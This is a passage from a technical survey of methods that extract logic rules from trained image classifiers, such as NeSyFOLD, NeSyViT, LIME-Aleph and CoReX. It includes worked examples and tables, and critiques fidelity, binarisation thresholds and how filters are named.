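1. Run the training images through the trained network and record how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds.
2. Reduce each response to on or off (this is called binarisation), which gives a table with a row for each image and a column for each filter.
3. Add a class to each row and run a program that learns rules from the table.
4. Remove the network's final layers and let the rules classify new images instead.

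This leaves two classifiers, the original network and a hybrid of filters and rules. The rules are built-in for the hybrid, because they compute every decision it makes, and extracted for the original network. Fidelity measures how often the two classifiers agree.

### ERIC

Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, applied this recipe to photographs of roads. They count a filter as on if the absolute values in its feature map add up to more than the filter's average over the training images. A decision-tree program then splits the images again and again, each time by the filter that best separates the outcomes, and every path through the tree becomes a rule. For a network that distinguished desert roads, forest roads and streets, one of the rules was

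LW ∧ ¬SG → street,

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". LW and SG are codes for two filters. Townsend and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated each filter most and named them "crowd" and "grass", so in English the rule is "if there are people and no grass, it is a street". Nobody would accept that as a definition of a street, but it works reasonably well when the only alternatives are desert and forest roads.

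The decision tree learns from the network's predictions, so the rules can reproduce the network's mistakes. In one case, both the network and the rules classified a forest road as a desert road. The road had grass beside it and perhaps too few trees to activate the tree filters.

Townsend and colleagues tested ten combinations of three road classes. The rules were on average about 10 percentage points less accurate than the network, but the drop in accuracy on test images ranged from 0.1 to 21.3 points. Deeper trees gave higher fidelity and longer programs. They also extracted rules from several layers at once, defining filters in one layer by filters in the layer below. With each added layer, accuracy fell and program size grew exponentially. The systems described in the rest of this section use a single layer.

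### NeSyFOLD's table and its default rules

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, kept the recipe but changed the threshold and the rule learner. They measure the response of filter k to image i by the norm of its feature map, the square root of the sum of the squared values. The threshold for each filter is

θₖ = 0.6 · (mean of its norms) + 0.7 · (standard deviation of its norms),

taken over all the training images.

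Suppose a filter's norms on five images are 1, 1, 2, 6 and 10. The mean is 4, the standard deviation is about 3.5, and the threshold is about 4.9, so the filter is off for the first three images and on for the last two. The table no longer shows that the fifth response was much stronger than the fourth. The result also depends on the threshold formula. If the threshold were the mean plus one standard deviation, which other researchers have used, the filter would be on only for the fifth image. Because the mean and standard deviation come from the training images, "on" means that a response is strong compared with this filter's responses to those images.

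The rule learner is FOLD-SE-M, a program that writes default rules. A default rule states what normally holds and then lists exceptions, as in "birds fly, unless they are penguins":

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

FOLD-SE-M adds conditions to a rule one at a time so that the rule covers many images of the target class and few others. If the rule still covers some images from other classes, the program swaps the positive and negative examples and learns a rule for the exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. One setting limits the ratio of images from other classes to images of the target class that the main part of a rule may cover. Another sets the minimum number of training images a rule must cover.

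In a 2023 workshop paper, also called *NeSyFOLD*, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta printed complete rule sets. One classified pictures of kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms and began with a rule for kitchens. Here it is with its exceptions, slightly rearranged and with one long name shortened to `toilet1`:

```
kitchen(X) :- cabinet1(X), not ab1(X), not ab2(X), not ab3(X).
ab1(X) :- not cabinet4(X), not cabinet8(X).
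ab2(X) :- bed1(X), not cabinet2(X).
ab3(X) :- toilet1(X), not cabinet5(X), not cabinet6(X).
```

The predicates `ab1`, `ab2` and `ab3`, short for "abnormal", define exceptions. Every other predicate stands for one filter, and an automatic procedure chose the words in its name. Padalkar and colleagues paraphrase the rule as "it has cabinets and no countertop-toilet-sink combination and no bed", which is simpler than what the program computes. Under `ab2`, an active bed filter rules out a kitchen only if `cabinet2` is off, so an image that activates both can still count as a kitchen. The first exception also requires `cabinet4` or `cabinet8` to be on. The whole set has nine rules and a size of 19, which is small for this kind of work, but even its first rule takes some effort to state correctly in English.

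As before, "not" means only that the program cannot prove something (negation by failure). `not bed1(X)` means that the filter's response did not exceed its threshold, so it can hold even for a room with a bed.

Unlike in αILP, the order of the rules also matters. The NeSyFOLD program checks its rules from top to bottom and stops at the first one that holds. In another rule set from the workshop paper, the last rule for choosing a class labels an image a forest road if a certain road filter is off. A kitchen might also meet that condition, but the rule applies only to images that failed every rule above it, so a reader has to take those failures into account. The s(CASP) interpreter can print a justification for a single image, showing which rule held and why its exceptions did not apply.

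### True labels or the network's answers?

In step 3 of the recipe, the class in each row can be either the true label or the network's prediction. ERIC uses the network's predictions. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) do not specify which they used, but a later experiment provides good evidence of which it was.

In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a network to make particular filters respond to particular classes, but never trained it to classify. It classified only 50% of bathroom and bedroom images correctly, no better than guessing. The rules extracted from it were 94% accurate and agreed with it on only 49% of the images. FOLD-SE-M must have learned these rules from the true labels, because rules learned from the network's answers would have reproduced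 its guesses. This experiment used the NeSyFOLD pipeline, so the 2024 rules very probably came from true labels as well.

In that case, FOLD-SE-M was solving the original classification problem with the network's filters as features, not imitating the network. The rules then agree with the network largely because both are usually right. For example, in the 2024 results for bathrooms and bedrooms, the network was 97% accurate and the rules were 92% accurate. Two classifiers with those accuracies must agree on at least 89% of the images, whatever they rely on, and the reported fidelity was 93%.

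It also means the rules may miss the network's peculiarities. If the final layers depend heavily on one filter but another predicts the true labels just as well, FOLD-SE-M could use either in a rule. The rule would show that the filters contain enough information to identify a bathroom, but not which information the network used.

### How much the rules lose

Padalkar and colleagues compared ERIC with NeSyFOLD, and with NeSyFOLD applied to a CNN trained further with a method called Elite BackProp. The table shows some of their results. Each entry in the last three columns lists fidelity (%), accuracy (%) and rule-set size.

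| Classes | Original CNN's accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD + Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97 | 89 / 89 / 52 | 93 / 92 / 28 | 93 / 92 / 12 |
| 3 rooms | 94 | 82 / 81 / 118 | 85 / 84 / 49 | 87 / 86 / 16 |
| 5 rooms | 85 | 65 / 63 / 171 | 67 / 64 / 131 | 70 / 67 / 30 |
| 10 rooms | 70 | 39 / 36 / 208 | 46 / 42 / 131 | 49 / 44 / 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98 | 73 / 73 / 626 | 75 / 75 / 418 | 85 / 85 / 99 |

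When the images show two kinds of room, NeSyFOLD loses five points of accuracy and its rules contain 28 conditions. With ten kinds, it loses 28 points, and its predictions differ from the network's on more than half of the images, so the rules don't describe the original classifier well.

The comparison with ERIC is not quite fair, because ERIC's figures come from Townsend and colleagues' own papers, while the accuracy in the second column is for Padalkar and colleagues' networks. For two other sets of classes, the ERIC paper gives its networks' accuracy on test images. On desert roads, driveways and highways, ERIC's rules scored 75.0%, down 8.6 points from its network's 83.6%, and NeSyFOLD's scored 79%, down 10 points from its network's 89%. On desert roads, forest roads and streets, each lost about four points. NeSyFOLD improves on ERIC more clearly in the size of its rule sets than in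 accuracy.

The ten-room result also depended on image selection, because Padalkar and colleagues built the rules using only the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident. In their earlier workshop paper, they reported a fidelity of only 23% on the same ten classes, with wide variation between runs. The selection probably explains much of the improvement to 46%, but it also means that FOLD-SE-M was given few of the difficult images that the hybrid would later have to classify.

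*Elite BackProp*, by Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, shortens the rules by changing how the network is trained. It ranks the filters for each class by how strongly they have responded to that class's images, and calls the top K the class's "elite". Training then adds a penalty whenever an image activates a filter outside its class's elite, so the network comes to rely on fewer filters per class. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta set K to 5 for most datasets and to 20 for the ten-room and traffic-sign datasets.

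In 2021 Kasioumis and colleagues tested the method with decision trees that learned from the network's answers. On three kinds of road, fidelity rose from 82.4% to 89.9%, and the number of different filters in the rules fell from 44 to 12. On six kinds of animal, fidelity rose from 57.7% to 72.7%. The CNN's accuracy also rose slightly in both cases. However, someone who wants to understand a network already in use gets rules for a retrained version, which may be just as accurate but work differently inside.

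### Why more classes make it worse

Binarisation keeps only one bit per filter, whereas the final layers of a CNN use the actual strength of every response. Padalkar and colleagues say accuracy falls with more classes because more filters are needed to represent them, so binarisation discards more information.

Suppose, for example, that a filter for desks typically gives a norm of 2 in bedrooms, 5 in home offices and 9 in offices. A threshold of 4 separates bedrooms from the other two, and a threshold of 7 separates home offices from offices. The filter can have only one threshold, so another filter has to make the other distinction. If the classes are only bedrooms and offices, one threshold is enough. The ten-room dataset could pose this problem because it includes bedrooms, hotel rooms, home offices, offices and conference rooms.

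NeSyFOLD's formula may add to the problem, because the threshold for counting a filter as on can fall as the number of classes grows. If every class has the same number of images, a filter might respond with strength s to every image of one class and not at all to the others. With two classes, the mean and standard deviation of its responses are both 0.5s, so the threshold is 0.65s. With ten classes, they are 0.1s and 0.3s, so the threshold is 0.27s. If a stray object in another kind of room produced a response of 0.4s, the filter would count as on with ten classes but off with two.

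The number of classes does not fully explain the differences in fidelity, which was much higher on 43 classes of traffic sign than on ten classes of room. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the signs' well-defined edges. If a filter responds strongly to one sign and hardly at all to the rest, almost any threshold will separate them. The original CNN also reached only 70% accuracy on the rooms.

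### Training the filters to be on or off

If binarisation causes the loss, it should help to train filters whose outputs are nearly binary already. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues did this in their 2025 paper. They assign K filters to each class and compute an output for each filter,

output = σ(norm − threshold),

where σ is the function from αILP's `closeby` predicate that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For an image of a bathroom, the target is 1 for the filters assigned to bathrooms and 0 for all the others. A cross-entropy loss measures the distance from these targets, and training minimises it together with the usual classification loss. After training, the researchers round each output to 0 or 1 and run FOLD-SE-M.

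The table compares several ways of doing this, with results averaged over seven datasets: the five above and the two sets of road classes. All figures except size are percentages.

| Training method | CNN accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Rule-set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 90 | 78 | 80 | 36 |
| Sparse filters, assigned by initial response | 89 | 86 | 87 | 24 |
| Sparse filters, assigned at random | 90 | 87 | 87 | 17 |
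| Assigned at random, no classification loss | 26 | 79 | 24 | 14 |

With random assignment, the gap between the CNN and the rules shrinks from 12 points to 3. The improvement is especially large on ten rooms, where the rules reach 61%, compared with 44% under Elite BackProp, and the rule-set size falls from 65 to 29. This supports the view that binarisation was a main cause of the gap, though the method also reserves filters for particular classes, which could help by itself.

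Random assignment works best, even though a filter assigned to bathrooms may have had nothing to do with bathtubs or sinks before training. It becomes a bathroom filter because the targets require it to respond to bathrooms and stay off otherwise. Heat maps suggest that these filters often respond to sensible things, such as toilets and sinks for bathrooms and beds for bedrooms. However, the targets are based on class labels alone, so they do not require any filter to detect sinks wherever they occur.

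The last row is the version from the label experiment above, which never learned to classify. Its rules are slightly more accurate on average than those from Elite BackProp, but they are unrelated to the network's outputs. A rule set can therefore be short and accurate yet useless as a description of the network it came from.

### NeSyViT and vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no filters of this kind in their last layers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and repeatedly updates every vector using information from the others. An extra vector, the CLS token, collects information about the whole picture, and the final layer normally uses it to choose a class. Each number in the CLS vector may reflect many things at once, so no single number is an obvious choice to turn into a predicate.

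In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) present NeSyViT, which adds such units by replacing the transformer's final layer with a "sparse concept layer". This layer turns the 768 numbers of the CLS token into 128 outputs between 0 and 1. They train the modified transformer with three losses, none of which is an ordinary classification loss.

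The *supervised contrastive loss* pulls together the output vectors of images with the same label and pushes apart those of images with different labels. For an image i, it is the average, over the other images p of the same class in the batch, of

−log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ].

Here zᵢ is the normalised output vector for image i, the sum runs over all the other images a in the batch, and τ is a positive number that controls how strongly differences in similarity between vectors affect the loss. The loss is low when zᵢ is much more similar to the vectors of its own class than to those of other classes.

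The *entropy loss* averages −[z log z + (1 − z) log(1 − z)] over all outputs z. An output of 0.5 contributes about 0.69 and an output of 0.99 only 0.06, so training moves outputs towards 0 or 1. The *sparsity loss* is the average size of the outputs, and it keeps most of them near 0.

After training, Padalkar and Gupta count every output above 0.5 as on, and FOLD-SE-M learns rules from the resulting table as before. They compare the hybrid with a standard transformer that keeps its usual final layer. These are Padalkar and Gupta's results, with accuracy in per cent:

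| Classes | Standard transformer | NeSyViT | Rules | Different predicates | Rule-set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 99 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 rooms | 98 | 99 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 97 | 99 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 91 | 98 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 rooms | 90 | 98 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 rooms | 76 | 94 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99 | 98 | 43 | 44 | 51 |
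| Average | 92.86 | 98 | 10.14 | 10.30 | 11.85 |

Systems with readable rules are rarely more accurate than the network they started from, and a gain of 18 points on ten rooms is very large. The gain probably comes from the new training, especially the contrastive loss, since binarisation only removes information and can't be the source. One could test this by putting an ordinary final layer on the retrained transformer and comparing its accuracy with that of the rules.

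NeSyViT retrains the vision transformer before it learns any rules, so its rules describe a new classifier and don't explain how an existing transformer reaches its decisions. Padalkar and Gupta don't report fidelity to the standard transformer, meaning how often the two agree, but it could not have been high on every dataset. On the ten-room dataset, the standard transformer classifies 76% of the images correctly and NeSyViT 94%, so they can agree on at most 82%. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review by Sawant and Krejčí, groups NeSyViT with NeSyFOLD as methods whose rules approximate an already-trained network. That description fits NeSyFOLD without Elite BackProp, but not NeSyViT.

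### Do the rules just restate the label?

NeSyViT's rules can still be useful as built-in rules for the new classifier, but the counts in the table suggest that they may contain very little information. There are two rules and two predicates for two classes, and 43 rules and 44 predicates for 43 classes. If each unit detects one class, a rule such as "the image is a bedroom if unit 106 is on" only restates what the unit has already detected.

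The seven datasets have 69 classes altogether, or 9.86 on average. Dividing the average rule-set sizes by this number gives the conditions per class for each method:

| Method | Average rule-set size | Conditions per class |
|---|---|---|
| ERIC | 211 | 21.4 |
| NeSyFOLD | 120 | 12.2 |
| NeSyFOLD + Elite BackProp | 36 | 3.7 |
| Sparse filters, assigned at random | 17 | 1.7 |
| NeSyViT | 11.85 | 1.2 |

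NeSyFOLD's rules are shorter than ERIC's because it uses a better rule learner. The other reductions in rule length come from training that ties units more closely to classes. For the traffic signs, the randomly assigned sparse filters give a rule-set size of 43, one condition per class.

NeSyViT has 128 units available and produces rules with a single condition for nearly every sign. If the units instead represented shared features, such as a red border or a triangular outline, there could be fewer predicates than classes, and most rules would combine several predicates. Six binary units have 64 possible combinations, enough to distinguish 43 signs.

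The losses help explain this. The outputs are never negative, so the similarity between two vectors can't fall below 0, and it approaches 0 only when the vectors have no active units in common. The contrastive loss therefore discourages two classes from sharing a unit. A unit that detected refrigerators in both kitchens and offices would make those classes more similar and increase the loss. The sparsity loss favours using as few units as possible for each class. Padalkar and Gupta write that training encourages each unit to activate mainly for images of one class.

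Rules and units don't always match one to one. The rule set for desert roads, driveways and highways has five rules but only three predicates, so some predicates appear more than once. The ten-room rules have 14 conditions, so at least a few of those rules combine units. When rules are applied in a fixed order, a class may also not need its own unit. For instance, one rule in the three-room set assigns an image to a class because a unit is off.

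A unit that identifies a class may also detect a real object. In that rule set, unit 106 consistently responds to beds, so "a bedroom is a room with a bed" is a reasonable explanation. Padalkar and Gupta found no clear concept for the other two units, which respond to mixed features. The distinction hardly matters for traffic signs, since each class is a single visual pattern.

In an informal test of NeSyFOLD's filters, Padalkar and colleagues trained a CNN on deserts, highways and lakes, then used the filters named "sand" and "water" in a handwritten rule stating that an image with both is a beach. The rule recognised 690 of 1,000 beach pictures, although the network had never trained on that class. But they applied the rule only to beaches, so the result doesn't show how many other pictures would have satisfied it. Beaches also look a little like both deserts and lakes, so filters that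 detected those scenes rather than sand and water might have done equally well.

On the whole, the evidence suggests that most of NeSyViT's units are class detectors. If so, the transformer has already classified the image as a bedroom before the rule is applied, and the rule only restates the result. Any ordinary classifier can be described just as briefly, with one single-condition rule per class: "the image belongs to class c if output c is the highest". Nobody would call that an explanation. Beyond a certain point, a smaller rule set may therefore explain less. Testing whether unit 106 detects beds or bedrooms would require pictures that show one without the other, such as a bed in a furniture shop or a bedroom photographed from an angle that hides the bed.

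## How are rules fitted to a classifier's answers?

An ILP system looks for clauses that reproduce the classifier's labels. It uses the classifier as an oracle, which outputs a label for any image but no explanation. The rules use words people already have for parts, colours and positions. NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT instead take their predicates from units inside a network, and people then have to work out what those units detect.

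As with ERIC, the rules have to be fitted to the classifier's own labels. In *HyDI*, Flügel and Mossakowski (2026) instead learned rules for classes of molecules from true labels, and they acknowledge that such rules can't be used to deduce how the neural network used alongside them works internally.

### LIME-Aleph, from picture to clause

Rabold and colleagues presented LIME-Aleph, the patch-swapping method described earlier, in 2019. They tested it on pictures 32 pixels square, each an 8-by-8 grid of tiles, with green, blue and cyan blocks on a red background. In the green-and-blue experiment, a picture was positive if it contained a green block to the left of a blue one. The trained network reached 93.47% accuracy on validation pictures and gave the picture to be explained a score of 89.83% for the positive class.

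The first step is to find the tiles that matter. For this, the program uses LIME, a common method for making heat maps. LIME divides a picture into patches called superpixels, hides random selections of them, and records the network's score each time. It then fits a linear formula to the scores:

score ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Versions that resemble the original count for more in the fit, so the weight wᵢ estimates how much patch i raises or lowers the score near this particular picture. LIME normally draws its patches along edges in the image, but here the tiles of the grid served as patches.

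LIME-Aleph keeps the k patches with the largest weights, whether positive or negative, because changing a patch with a strongly negative weight could also flip the answer. In this experiment k was 3, which left the green block, the blue block and one background tile.

The program then writes facts about these tiles. It matches each tile's average colour to the nearest named colour and records which of six spatial relations hold between the tiles: `left_of`, `right_of`, `top_of`, `bottom_of`, `on` and `under`. The relation `on` requires one tile to sit directly on another, while `top_of` only requires it to be higher.

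For each recorded relation, the program then swaps the two tiles in the picture, updates the facts to match, and sends the new picture to the network. Pictures that score at least 0.8 become positive examples, and the rest become negative ones. These pictures and the original gave the three positive and four negative examples mentioned earlier.

Finally, Aleph searches for a clause. It picks a positive example and writes the most specific clause that describes it, using all the available facts as conditions. It then looks for a shorter clause, made from some of those conditions, that covers many positive examples and few negative ones. If any positive examples remain uncovered, it starts again with one of them. Here a single clause was enough (rewritten with the predicates used earlier):

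```
pos(X) :- in(O1,X), colour(O1,green),
          in(O2,X), colour(O2,blue), left_of(O1,O2).
```

The clause reproduced all seven answers and left out the background tile. However, the seven answers probably came from fewer than seven different pictures. Three tiles form only three pairs, so swapping one pair at a time can produce at most three new pictures. The program may have recorded each pair under two relations, such as "green is left of blue" and "blue is right of green", and made the same swap for both, which would explain the total of seven. In that case, the clause was fitted to the network's answers to four different pictures.

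### Why the tower rule was too general

A second experiment used towers. A tower has a blue block at the bottom, with a green and a cyan block stacked directly on it in either order. With k = 3, the program produced five positive and six negative examples, and Aleph returned this clause:

```
pos(X) :- in(O1,X), colour(O1,cyan), in(O2,X), on(O1,O2).
```

The rule requires only that a cyan block sits on something, and it was right for nine of the eleven examples (81.82%). These numbers are enough to reconstruct what probably happened. Suppose the original tower was green, cyan and blue from top to bottom, and the program selected those three blocks.

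| Order, top to bottom | Change to the original | Examples | Real tower? | Clause's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green, cyan, blue | none | 1 | yes | positive |
| cyan, green, blue | upper two swapped | 4 | yes | positive |
| green, blue, cyan | lower two swapped | 4 | no | negative |
| blue, cyan, green | top and bottom swapped | 2 | no | positive |

Two neighbouring blocks give four relations (`on`, `under`, `top_of`, `bottom_of`), and the top and bottom blocks give two, which explains the repeats. If the network classified all four pictures correctly, there would be five positive and six negative examples, and the clause would make two errors, the same numbers as in the experiment.

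With k = 4, Aleph instead returned a clause that requires a cyan block somewhere above a blue one. That clause is right for all four orders in the table, but it would also accept cyan, blue and green from top to bottom, which is not a tower. No single swap turns the original picture into that one, so the program never ran the network on it. Two swaps in a row would have produced this counterexample.

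Rabold (2024), in *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, describes choosing settings such as k as an open problem. He also points out that swapping two parts of an image can leave holes. Tiles on a grid can be swapped without this problem, but swapping a cup and a dog in a photograph would leave a dog-shaped gap around the cup.

### Rules for one image and rules for a class

LIME-Aleph's clauses are local rules, meaning that each one explains a single classification and applies only to similar images. A global rule describes how the classifier treats a whole class. A clause can be accurate for images similar to the one it explains and still be inaccurate for the class as a whole.

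An early test that Rabold describes shows this clearly. He and his colleagues generated drawings of graves and defined a grave as "iron age" if it had at least two of three properties: a narrow outline, a northward orientation and thick corner stones. They used the definition itself to label the drawings, without training a network. For each grave they wanted to explain, they gave Aleph a sample of 19 others and weighted each by

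1 / (1 + d)²,

where d is its distance from the grave in question. A drawing at distance 1 therefore counted a quarter as much as an identical one.

For one grave with all three properties, Aleph's explanation was that a grave is iron age if it faces north. This is false for the class, because a north-facing grave with neither of the other properties doesn't qualify. For another such grave, Aleph returned two clauses, "faces north" and "is narrow and has thick corner stones". The two graves differed in their number of stones, which didn't affect the class, so the difference between the explanations must have come from the sampled graves or their weights. Someone who saw only one explanation couldn't know this.

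Local and global rules both need examples that show where a class ends. In 1970 Patrick Winston called such examples *near misses*, meaning negative examples that differ from a positive one in very few respects. He used arches made of toy blocks, in which two upright bricks support a third block without touching each other. If the uprights touch, the structure is a near miss, and comparing it with a real arch shows that the gap matters. A single brick lying on the floor is also a negative example, but it lacks so many features of an arch that the comparison doesn't show which ones matter.

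When a swap in LIME-Aleph changes the network's answer, the program has in effect made a near miss. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021) instead search an existing set of examples for near misses. Their program then changes the learned rule as little as possible so that the rule covers the near miss but not the original. For the arch, the condition that the uprights do not meet would change to require that they do.

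### Finding eyes and mouths in hidden layers

In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) fitted global rules to three CNNs (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50) trained to recognise properly arranged faces. Each picture was a collage with two eyes, a nose and a mouth, either in their usual places (positive) or shuffled among those places (negative). After training on 18,002 collages, each network classified more than 99% of 1,998 test pictures correctly.

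To write facts about a face, the researchers had to know where its parts were. They used the networks' own hidden layers to find them. At each position in a layer, the filter outputs form a vector v. For each concept c (eyes, nose or mouth), the researchers learned a vector v_c and a threshold t_c, and they counted the concept as present at a position if

v_c · v > t_c.

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the filter outputs, so it is a linear map from the hidden layer to a concept. Learning this map required about 450 collages with the parts already marked. Repeated runs gave different vectors for the same concept, so the researchers combined the results of several runs.

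The detected regions only roughly matched the marked ones. Their overlap, the area they shared divided by the total area they covered, was between about 0.22 and 0.35, partly because the hidden layers have a low resolution. But the rules only needed approximate positions. The program placed the nose and the mouth each at the centre of its largest detected region, and the eyes at the centres of their two largest regions. It then used these positions to determine which parts were above or to the left of others.

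Aleph learned from 100 of the test pictures, 50 that the network had classified as faces and 50 that it had not. The researchers chose those with scores closest to 0.5, hoping to capture the boundary between the classes. However, the selection included scores of 0 and 1, so some of these pictures were not close calls at all. This is the clause for VGG16:

```
face(X) :- in(O1,X), isa(O1,nose), in(O2,X), isa(O2,mouth),
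           top_of(O1,O2), in(O3,X), top_of(O3,O1).
```

The clause requires a nose above a mouth and a third part above the nose. It agreed with the network on 99.60% of the 1,998 test pictures, or all but eight. The clause learned for ResNeXt-50 was the same and agreed with that network on 99.75% of the pictures. AlexNet's clause used slightly different relations and reached 99.05%. The test set included the 100 pictures used for learning, but they made up only 5% of it.

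The clause can be this short because the parts can be arranged in so few ways. Two eyes, a nose and a mouth can fill four places in 12 ways if the eyes are interchangeable, and only the normal face satisfies the clause. The third part must therefore be an eye, although the clause doesn't name it.

This also means a network could give the right answers without checking everything in the clause. If the nose is in the middle and the mouth is at the bottom, the eyes must be at the top. A network that ignored the eyes could still classify every collage correctly, and Aleph would receive the same labels and return the same clause. VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 may therefore have the same clause only because they solve the same task, even if they rely on different features.

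The search inside the hidden layers doesn't rule this out, because later layers may not use the information about eyes that the search finds. Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid acknowledge that their chosen concepts may not align well with the features that matter for the network's decisions. An entirely separate eye detector would have worked just as well for Aleph.

### A clause that matches every answer while the network uses a texture

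A network may even rely on something that no predicate describes. Suppose the task is to recognise collages in which an eye lies above a mouth. When the software that makes the collages blends each part into the skin, it leaves a faint ripple wherever an eye lies above a mouth, and nowhere else. The network learns to detect only the ripple.

Aleph receives facts about eyes and mouths, together with the network's answers, and returns a sensible clause:

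```
pos(X) :- in(O1,X), isa(O1,eye), in(O2,X), isa(O2,mouth),
          top_of(O1,O2).
```

| Picture | Eye above mouth | Ripple | Network's answer | Clause's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collage with an eye above a mouth | yes | yes | positive | positive |
| Any other collage | no | no | negative | negative |
| Eye above a mouth, ripple painted over | yes | no | negative | positive |
| No eye above a mouth, ripple painted in | no | yes | positive | negative |

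Fidelity is 100% on the software's own collages (the first two rows), however many pictures we test. Better concept detectors wouldn't help, because every fact about the eyes and mouths is already correct. Using the same software to swap the parts wouldn't help either, because the ripple would appear and disappear with the arrangement.

The clause and the network give different answers only when someone changes the texture and leaves the parts where they are. A person would have to suspect the texture to try this, and nothing in the clause suggests it. Adding a predicate for ripples would let Aleph express the correct explanation, but that explanation would fit the collages no better than the current clause does.

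### Later systems

*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) presents CoReX, which tries to choose concepts that influence the network's answers. It works backwards from the network's score for a class, dividing the score among the filters of the last convolutional layer according to how much each contributed. The most relevant filters become predicates, which people can name by looking at example images. Aleph then learns rules about these filters and their positions, using the network's answers as labels.

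In one example, a CoReX rule distinguishes a teapot from a vase by a spout to the right of a handle. This works only for teapots that point to the right, so a global description needs more clauses to cover the others.

The rules agreed with the networks on 98.6% to 100% of images in tests on collage faces, photographs of people, teapots and vases, and slides of human tissue. Finzel and colleagues appear to have measured this agreement on the same images from which Aleph learned the rules, which is a much easier test than using new images. The rule sets could also be large, with 44 different concepts used for 500 collage faces from the training data. Switching off the filters named in the rules made most of the networks less accurate, but it had no effect on the teapot network, even though the rules agreed with that network on 99.7% of images.

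Stan and colleagues found that work on extracting symbolic explanations from trained networks levelled off after 2020, while systems with built-in symbolic reasoning became more common. Two systems from 2026 still explain an existing image classifier from the outside, but neither uses ILP.

One is OCCAM, which Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026) describe in *OCCAM*. It applies the idea of altered images to ordinary photographs. A multimodal language model lists things in the photograph, a second model outlines each one, and a third paints over it with a plausible background. OCCAM then measures how much the classifier's score for its original answer drops:

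effect of a concept = score for the original photograph − score without the concept.

OCCAM combines these effects across many photographs to show what the classifier tends to rely on for each class. Painting over an object avoids the holes that swapping can leave. But OCCAM only removes things, so it can't test whether a spout has to be to the right of a handle. Object size also complicates the comparison. In the macaw example, removing "parrot" lowered the score far more than removing "beak" or "eye", as expected if removing the parrot removes the whole bird.

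The other system, FLUENT, selects from rules that experts have already written. In an example from *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), the rule for a green metallic sweat bee requires a green head and thorax and pollen on the hind legs, and excludes a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs. FLUENT combines the classifier's label with separate predictions about these features, allows for the known error rates of both, and picks the rule with the most support. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the chosen rule is "not a reconstruction of the classifier's internal decision process". If a bee classifier relied on the background of the photographs, FLUENT could still explain its correct answers with the experts' rule about hair and pollen.

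## Do the words in a rule mean what they say?

Renaming a predicate does not change what a logic program computes. If someone replaced `bed1` with `xq7` throughout NeSyFOLD's kitchen rules, the program would classify every picture as before, with the same accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy and fidelity therefore don't measure whether the filter behind `bed1` detects beds, but anyone who translates the rules into English assumes that it does.

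How much to trust a name in a rule depends on where the name came from. NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT train the network first and then name its units. Other systems start with named predicates and learn a detector for each from class labels, and one recent system uses language models to choose the names.

### Naming a filter from its ten strongest images

Townsend and colleagues named ERIC's filters by hand. Padalkar and colleagues automated this step for NeSyFOLD, using a set of photographs in which people had marked the object that each pixel belongs to. For each filter in the rules, their program finds the ten marked photographs with the strongest response. It enlarges the filter's feature map to the size of the photograph and keeps only the area where the filter responds. For each kind of object c, it computes

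score(c) = (highlighted pixels that belong to c) / (all highlighted pixels).

The program adds up the scores over the ten photographs and rescales the totals. The filter gets the names of the top-scoring object and any others whose scores are within a set margin of the top score. In one example, the scores are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers. With a margin of 0.1, the filter's name is `cabinets1_door1`. The number after each word distinguishes filters that share that word, so `cabinet1` and `cabinet8` in the kitchen rules are two different filters.

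Padalkar and colleagues call this score IoU (intersection over union), but it divides the overlap by the highlighted area alone, which favours large objects. A true IoU would divide by the total area that the highlight and the object cover together. Suppose a filter highlights 100 pixels, 60 on a wall and 40 on a sink, and the whole wall covers 20,000 pixels and the whole sink 50. The scores are 0.6 for the wall and 0.4 for the sink, so the filter is labelled `wall1`. The true IoU is 60/20,040 ≈ 0.003 for the wall and 40/110 ≈ 0.36 for the sink, which would make the label `sink1`. The choice of formula therefore changes the word in the rule, though the filter might really respond to taps.

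Ten photographs are also a small sample for naming a filter. The condition `bed1(X)` holds whenever the filter's response exceeds its threshold. Under NeSyFOLD's formula, that threshold is below the mean response if the standard deviation is less than about 57% of the mean, so the condition would then hold for an image with an average response. It could hold for thousands of the 12,000 training images in a three-class set, and a name that fits the images with the strongest responses may not fit those with weaker ones.

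### Measuring adherence

Padalkar and colleagues tested the filters' names on three sets of classes, two of roads and one of rooms. They took test images that the hybrid of filters and rules had classified correctly, found the rule that applied to each, and looked at the area each active filter highlighted. If they could see at least one of the objects in the filter's name, they counted the filter as matching its name on that image. They did this for four margins between 0.05 and 0.2.

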